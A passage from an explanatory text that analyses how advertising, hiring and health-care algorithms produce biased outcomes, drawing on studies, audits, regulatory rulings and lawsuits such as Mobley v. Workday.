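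Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that other advertisers had outbid the careers website for views by women. Facebook sells each view by auction, and an advert's chance of winning depends on its bid and the predicted chance of a click. A bid of 20 cents per click is worth 33.4 cents per thousand views at women's average click rate of 0.167%, and 26.2 cents at men's rate of 0.131%. Suppose shops will pay 40 cents for a thousand views by women and 25 cents for a thousand by men. The careers advert then loses the auctions for women and wins those for men, even though women click on it more often.

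Some evidence supports this account. On average, Facebook recommended that advertisers bid more to reach women than men, and the difference was especially large at the ages where women missed the advert most. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men who clicked to buy something, which might explain why shops would pay more to reach women.

The role of cost has to be inferred from what other advertisers were probably bidding, because the website paid only for the auctions it won. A click cost it 12.086 cents on average for men and 12.087 cents for women, but this similarity doesn't rule out the explanation, since the averages leave out the expensive auctions the website lost.

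Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook was trying to get equal numbers of clicks from different groups, which would mean showing the advert less to people who click more. They found no sign of this across age groups. However, men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507, a difference of less than 2%, so their check does not fully rule this out.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the role of money more directly by running identical Facebook adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Since only the budget differed, this is good evidence that adverts cost more to show to women and that advertisers with little to spend reach fewer women.

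If fewer women saw the advert because they cost more to reach, the gap shows a conflict of objectives, since it could arise even if every prediction were accurate. The advert was meant to reach both sexes, as a regulator would want, but the auction gave each view to whoever offered the platform the most for it. Gary Becker's argument that competition erodes discrimination fails here because it assumes that rejected workers are cheap to hire, and these women were expensive to reach.

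To correct the imbalance, Lambrecht and Tucker tried to set up a separate campaign for women, so that they could pay more and reach equal numbers of women and men. Facebook automatically rejected it, because US federal law does not allow employment adverts to target one sex. The shops selling household goods faced no such restriction, although their bids had helped to cause the imbalance. A regulator would not have spotted the problem by reading the platform's code, which probably contained only an instruction to keep advertisers' costs low. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that the same problem would affect adverts for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

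Cost cannot fully explain who sees an advert, however. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran a science advert aimed at high schools, and girls and boys cost the same to reach. Girls still received 24 fewer views than boys on average. Adding the word "girl" or similar content to the headings did not help, because the platform then showed the advert less overall.

### Delivery that follows stereotypes

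Platforms also predict who will find an advert interesting. To isolate the effect of this prediction, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all faced the same competition from other advertisers. They asked Facebook to aim for clicks.

Their adverts covered eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook reports an audience's sex but not its race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience with only White voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others. They could then use Facebook's breakdown by location to estimate the race of the people who had seen each advert.

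Although the advertiser had not requested an audience of any particular gender or race, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

Ali and colleagues found that an advert's picture had the most influence on who was shown it. In one test, they made photographs 98% transparent, so that users saw what looked like a blank white square, and offered the adverts to all US users. The audience was about 60% male when the hidden pictures showed stereotypically male interests and about 45% male when they showed stereotypically female ones. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used the result to choose the audience.

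Whether this is a conflict of objectives or a flawed model depends on whether the software's predictions were right. If men are more likely to click on lumber adverts, showing the adverts mostly to men produces more clicks for the same money. That benefits the platform and the employer but conflicts with a regulator's aim of equal access to jobs. If the software only attached a stereotype to a photograph, the employer pays for a narrower audience without any benefit.

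One test points towards the second possibility. The researchers ran an advert for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics, then swapped their pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the two audiences had reversed, but neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. But clicks are rare, so such a short test could easily have missed a real change.

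Clicks are also only a rough guide to what an employer wants, so an employer that asks the platform for cheap clicks has already accepted an objective somewhat different from its own. Someone may click out of curiosity and never apply, and the platform may never show the vacancy to a well-qualified person who rarely clicks on adverts.

These results cover particular adverts on one platform in 2019 and do not establish how skewed job adverts were in general. Facebook had by then agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job adverts by age, sex or postcode. That change did not address the skew, which arose without any such targeting.

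### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

The campaign group Global Witness repeated this kind of test in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women.

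Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025, the institute found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had committed indirect sex discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain the ruling in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The institute treated displaying job adverts as a service, which brought Meta under Dutch equal-treatment law. It held that the test results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. Meta therefore had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it.

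According to MediaLaws, Meta accepted that data on sex could be part of the algorithm. The software learns from what users click on, so if women have clicked on childcare jobs, it will show childcare jobs to more women, who then have few other jobs to click on. When journalists asked about this, Meta said that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by sex. That did little to address the complaint, which was about how Meta itself delivers adverts after the advertiser has chosen the audience.

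In a decision dated 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, also found indirect sex discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Global Witness brought the case with two French women's groups, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to explain how, according to the longer version of the Reuters story on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options".

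Under the Dutch reasoning, no one has to show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. A platform could predict clicks perfectly and still have to change its algorithm, perhaps losing some clicks. The regulator and the platform then want different things. The rulings do not establish how many clicks the platform would lose, and the loss might be small if some of the skew comes from stereotyped readings of pictures.

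### What a screening model predicts

After people have applied, the developer's choice of what to predict matters as much as it does in lending. Li and colleagues describe three common ways to train a screening model:

- It can predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant. Every past application then provides an example, but the model imitates the recruiters, including their mistakes.
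- It can predict whether the company would hire the applicant, counting everyone who never got an interview as a failure. This turns each rejected résumé into evidence against similar people.
- It can predict hiring using only the people who did get an interview. This gives far fewer examples, but separates the recruiter's choice from the applicant's results.

Their data show that the first method can mislead. A model of recruiters' choices ranked a randomly chosen interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time. A model of who would be hired after an interview ranked a hired applicant above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. Recruiters' preferences were easier to predict, but among the people they interviewed, those preferences had almost no relationship to whom the company hired. A vendor comparing only the two figures might still pick the first model.

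Some well-known failures fit this pattern. Amazon built a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. An audit of another model found that the features it favoured most were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Both models may have copied earlier decisions accurately, even though they look flawed because an employer gains nothing from hiring people called Jared.

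### Exploiting old records or learning about new people

Even a model with a sensible target can rely too heavily on past data. If a company has interviewed few music graduates, its records contain little evidence about them. A model that picks the applicants with the best predicted results may then keep passing over them, so the company never finds out how good they are.

Computer scientists call this the conflict between exploitation, which uses what one already knows, and exploration, which takes a chance in order to learn. Li and colleagues compared two algorithms that treat it differently. The exploiting algorithm scores applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

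score = predicted chance of hire + α × B

B is larger for people whose characteristics are unusual in the company's records. With a single characteristic x, it is

B = |x − x̄| / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²)

Here x̄ is the average of x, and the sum runs over past interviewees. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. The parameter α sets the value placed on learning. Li and colleagues set it to 1.96, which makes the score roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

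Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past interviewees studied music, and x is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Then x̄ is 0.1 and the sum of squared deviations from it is 90, so music graduates get a bonus of 1.96 × 0.9 / √90, or 18.6 percentage points. Everyone else gets 2.1 points. A music graduate with a predicted chance of 20% therefore scores 38.6 and ranks above an applicant who didn't study music and has a predicted chance of 30%, who scores 32.1.

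After more interviews, the records cover 2,000 people, including 400 music graduates. The bonus is now 8.8 points for music graduates and 2.2 for competing applicants. If music graduates still have a predicted chance of 20%, they score 28.8 against their competitors' 32.2 and lose their place. If they did better than expected, their predicted chance has risen, and they can keep their place with only a small bonus.

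The researchers used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each choose among those from January 2018 to April 2019, adding new results as they went. Each algorithm selected as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed.

| | Recruiters | Exploiting algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
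|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The recruiters gave about 214 of the 2,275 interviews in this period to Black or Hispanic applicants. The exploiting algorithm would have given them about 96, and the exploring algorithm about 553. Either algorithm would have roughly tripled the hire rate.

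The hire rates are estimates because nobody knows how applicants who were not interviewed would have performed. Li and colleagues inferred this from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in five people with a certain background, for example, the researchers counted each of those results five times. This works only if recruiters were not identifying good candidates from information missing from the data. This assumption seems reasonable here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardized information as the researchers.

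The company assigned applications to screeners at random, which provided another check. Some screeners were much stricter than others, but the few people they let through were hired no more often than those let through by lenient screeners, which suggests that the screeners were not good judges. Among applicants interviewed only because they had drawn a lenient screener, those whom either algorithm scored highly did better. High scorers in this group were more often Black or Hispanic under the exploring algorithm and less often under the exploiting one.

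### Race as an input

The exploring algorithm's effect on diversity depended partly on its use of race. Both algorithms took applicants' race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, so being Black or Hispanic could itself increase an applicant's bonus for unfamiliarity. A US employer that scored people this way would risk a disparate treatment claim.

Li and colleagues therefore ran the exploring algorithm again without those details. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share, and the hire rate fell slightly. Asian applicants' share rose from 43% to 63%, while White applicants' share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so the first version had treated being Asian as familiar. Without that information, some Asian applicants stood out for their unusual education or work history.

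The 14% figure is more relevant to an employer worried about the law. It also shows that exploration does not reliably produce a particular demographic result, because a group's share depends on what else is unusual about its members.

A quota did much worse. When the researchers made the exploiting algorithm's selections match the racial mix of the applicant pool in each batch of 100 applications, the estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. Strong minority candidates do not arrive at a steady rate, but the quota forced the algorithm to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, however many were strong. The exploring algorithm could select several from one batch and none from another. A quota applied over a longer period might reduce the hire rate less, though Li and colleagues did not report such a test.

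### Short-run and long-run profit

Exploration leads to fewer hires at first. At the estimated rates, an employer that interviews 100 people a month would make 32 hires with the exploiting algorithm and 27 with the exploring one, so after a year of exploring it would be 60 hires behind. If what it had learned then brought it three more hires a month than the exploiting algorithm would, it would take another 20 months to catch up.

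A recruitment manager whose bonus depends on this year's hires would therefore exploit, even if the company would do better by exploring. The loan examiners in Dobbie and colleagues' study had a similar incentive because their employer judged them on early defaults. For a patient company, the exploiting algorithm is flawed because it doesn't maximize what the company wants. But a company that needs to fill vacancies quickly has a real conflict with a regulator that wants unfamiliar applicants to get a chance.

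In the company's data, the exploring algorithm's disadvantage in hire rate seemed to disappear fairly soon. The exploiting algorithm's estimated hire rate drifted down, and by the end of the 16 months it was essentially equal to the exploring algorithm's. But these monthly estimates are noisy, and the difference was never statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also simulated a larger change, in which Black applicants steadily improved until every one of them would be hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner, because the exploiting algorithm selected too few Black applicants for interviews to gather much evidence of it. When the researchers instead simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected.

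A regulator therefore could not count on exploration to keep a group's share high if the group did poorly by the employer's own measure. In theory, exploration also has little advantage when the employer already has plenty of records and applicants are not changing. The long-run interests of the employer and the regulator coincide only to the extent that the employer has been underestimating applicants.

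Employers have a better reason to explore than lenders, because they can keep what they learn from interviews to themselves, while a bank's competitors can see how its borrowers repaid. Li and colleagues point out that an employer's advantage from exploring might still shrink if many companies began doing it, because they would then compete for the same overlooked candidates.

### Algorithms against recruiters

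The recruiters in this study did poorly, unlike the imaginary fair recruiter with whom critics sometimes compare hiring algorithms. Black people made up 9% of applicants but only 5% of those interviewed. Among interviewed applicants on whom the recruiters and the exploiting algorithm disagreed, the company hired 5% to 8% of those the recruiters preferred and 17% to 20% of those the algorithm preferred.

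Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which employers across many industries discriminated against Black applicants. They also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that companies got worse results when managers overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations. Lambrecht and Tucker, despite their own findings about adverts, cite work by Bo Cowgill suggesting that algorithmic hiring decisions may be less biased than human ones.

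The comparison in *Hiring as Exploration* still has important limits because it is a reconstruction from one company's records, and neither algorithm chose real interviewees. When an algorithm picked someone whom the recruiters had rejected, the researchers had no result to add to its records, so it learned more slowly than it would have in use.

The decision to hire is also the company's own judgement. Interviewers graded candidates partly on "cultural fit", so an algorithm that predicts their votes may reproduce their prejudices. The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. In that small group, people whom the algorithms ranked higher tended to do somewhat better at work, while those whom recruiters favoured did no better and perhaps worse.

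The recruiters' weak results are hard to explain as a conflict between profit and fairness, since the exploring algorithm improved on both their hire rate and their diversity. The exploiting algorithm is a harder case for a regulator, because an employer that adopted it could truthfully say that it made more hires from the same number of interviews and interviewed more women, even though it interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as before.

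## Who answers for bias in hiring software

The vendor of a screening tool, usually also its developer, markets it to employers as fast and accurate. Employers make the formal decision to hire or reject. Applicants pay neither firm. If the tool is unfair to them, the vendor can say that it rejected nobody, and the employer can say that it relied on a product it did not design.

Both may be partly right, because a disparity can depend on the vendor's scores and the employer's cut-off together. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the top half consists of 52 men and 48 women. An employer that considers the top half passes women at 92% of the men's rate. But the 20 highest scorers are 14 men and 6 women, so an employer that considers only those 20 passes women at 43% of the men's rate.

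Neither the vendor nor the employer has much reason to pay for a bias test. Suppose 100 employers use a biased tool, and legal claims over the bias cost them an average of 1,000 a year each. Finding and fixing the bias would cost 40,000, which is less than their combined annual loss of 100,000 but forty times what the average employer would save in a year. The vendor could cover the cost by charging each customer an extra 400, but employers that don't expect a lawsuit may prefer a cheaper, untested product. Testing also creates a legal risk, because a firm that finds a disparity must either fix it or explain later why it did not.

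US law gives employers some reason to ask questions about hiring software. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) said the EEOC had made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. But there have been few lawsuits, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used such software, according to experts cited in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

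### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to solve this problem with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which makes employers pay for bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require such audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check its tool every year for disparities by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants in the city that it uses the tool.

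These duties fall only on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. This makes audits harder, because employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of its model.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is

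0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a hiring tool whose impact ratio is below the 0.8 in the EEOC's guideline, provided it publishes the figure. The law sets no minimum ratio, but other discrimination laws still apply.

Many tools score applicants instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. In the earlier example, the auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.92 for both employers, even though one of them read only the top 20 applications. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the law for relying on measures that do not represent how employers use the tools.

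### Why a missing audit proves little

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students helped Wright and colleagues check whether 391 employers were publishing what the law required. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and recruitment pages, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
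| Without vacancies in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers are low, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

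Suppose two employers use the same tool. One weights the tool's score at 40%, and experience and references at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30% and the other two criteria at 35% each, so it does not. An applicant to both companies could not know this.

An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Some employers may also have sent notices by email or put their audits where the students didn't find them. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

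The sample came mostly from companies that recruit Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about hiring in shops or warehouses. But the uncertainty would affect a study of any employers. Wright and colleagues recommend that future laws cover every system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below the 0.8 standard. But auditors told a related research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that standard. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

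An employer can have a financial reason to withhold unfavorable audit results. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the claimants could use a published ratio of 0.75 as evidence. The employer's lawyers might therefore advise it to risk the fine, in which case employers would be least likely to publish results for the most biased tools.

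### What auditors can establish

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that vague rules would let firms select favorable results. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

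Gerchick and colleagues then examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that low ratios were rare, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios for different combinations of race and sex. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's tool passes 150 of 300 men and 150 of 300 women, while another's passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The pooled pass rates are 50% for men and 45% for women, so both employers can publish a ratio of 0.90, although the second employer's own ratio is 0.60. Auditors can also use artificial test data if there are too few real records.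 In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people.

Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. If n women are known to have applied and the tool selected s of them, then x further applicants of unknown sex mean that women's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

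s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 36% of the 100 applicants known to be women and 40% of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, women's selection rate would be 36/150, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.43.

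Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, an unlikely worst case. When they instead divided the missing applicants among groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Either way, many of the audits cannot support a confident claim that a tool is fair. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group.

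Two of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

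The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company published its results.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But its review could not have shown how common violations were. Researchers had identified those 32 companies from audits the companies had already published, so the review left out any company that ignored the law completely.

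Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting Group carries out these audits, write that the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to go looking for violations, but the comptroller's office concluded that it had that power.

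Enforcement may have become tougher since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026 and has received more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises firms to list the automated hiring tools they use.

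New York City's Local Law 144 made some employers more cautious about hiring software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefit depends on how the employer selects people instead. The law does not require audits of human recruiters, who interviewed few Black applicants in Li and colleagues' study.

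### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California could make vendors share the responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in federal court in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Three other named plaintiffs have joined him, and the case now includes claims of discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

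Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the plaintiffs need another reason to hold it liable. They argue that it acted as the employers' agent, because employers let its software do screening that recruiters traditionally did. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to proceed. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore let the plaintiffs sue a vendor, but it did not establish how the software behaves.

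*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the court limited the argument that a software vendor is the employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

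In May 2025, the court provisionally certified the age claim as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Applicants aged 40 and over can join if Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but not if an employer filtered them out using only its own criteria. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

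About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software, according to court filings that Sellers cites. But employers can use the software without turning on its AI features, so this figure does not show how many people the AI screened out.

In 2026, Workday tried to have newer parts of the case dismissed, arguing that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing, Lin said that argument would leave the company subject to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. On 22 June, she ruled that California law could apply because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there.

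Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. It told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that its technology considers "only" job qualifications, not protected traits. A tool that ignores those traits can still cause a disparate impact through factors such as employment gaps.

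The company also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot check this for Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well a résumé's skills fit a job advert. In May 2026, the court ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of this feature confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom warns that employers may therefore be unable to rely on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions.

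The plaintiffs also failed to get applicant data from Workday's customers. The court found in July 2026 that employers keep these records in password-protected accounts, which Workday's contracts prevent it from opening freely. A thorough test for bias would need both the model and the results, but Workday has only limited access to the results, employers usually cannot inspect the model, and rejected applicants have access to neither.

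On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, so the court would have to consider responsibility job by job. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective.

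Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. Finding a disparity would require comparing how often older and younger applicants succeeded. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

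Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If vendors can be liable for what their own AI does but not for criteria that employers choose, they will have a stronger reason to test their models. They could also reduce their legal risk by letting employers choose more of the settings, without making the results any fairer.

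## Safety: harms missing from the developer's objective

A lawsuit like Mobley's gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only if the people the firm harms find out, sue and can collect damages. Safety can drop out of a firm's objective long before anyone sues. A model may predict something easy to measure instead of the harm that matters. A bad decision may hurt patients or bystanders instead of the firm. Or the worst possible loss may exceed the firm's assets, so the firm has no financial reason to consider the part it couldn't pay.

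### Health-care costs as a measure of need

Many US hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

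The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the tool's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, and could compare these with patients' later diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

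The tool did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the tool predicted a patient's medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment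 of Black patients may all have reduced the care these patients received.

To measure the effect of the label (the outcome a model learns to predict), the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The larger change in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. None of the new models produced such a large shift.

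Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools, so profit doesn't explain all of this. They did so partly because every insurance claim records a cost, while health has no single measure. But saving money was also one of the program's aims, and changing the label from cost to health made the model worse at identifying expensive patients. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the health model. A buyer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would therefore prefer the cost model.

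After Obermeyer and colleagues shared their results with the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the bias. An experimental version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, and the developer began working with the researchers on a better model. The developer could easily have missed the bias on its own, because testing the tool's cost predictions would have shown almost nothing wrong.

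### Denied care and the cost to patients

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans, mostly for people aged 65 and over. The US government pays them a set amount per member, so they keep money they do not spend on care. If a plan stops paying for a patient's rehabilitation too early, most of the harm falls on the patient and family rather than the plan, just as defaults harmed borrowers' relatives in the earlier lending example.

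Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth, one of the largest US insurers, of using an algorithm called nH Predict in this way. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives a critic's account of the case. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, built the tool, which compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care they should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

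According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target could turn an estimate based on other patients into a limit on care, even if the estimate were right on average.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the lawsuit began, the company said the tool was a guide to help families and care providers plan for a patient's needs. It said its own coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit had no merit.

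The evidence doesn't establish the "90% error rate" that news reports often attribute to the tool. The figure comes from the complaint's allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals have shown only about 0.18% of all denials to be wrong. The other denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The 90% rate can't be applied to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

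The low appeal rate matters more for the insurer's incentives. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 requests for care worth $5,000 each. If two patients appeal and both win, it pays $10,000 and saves $4.99 million. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. With 120 appeals and 96 successes, the insurer would still save $4.52 million. Potter's figures include denials made without an algorithm.

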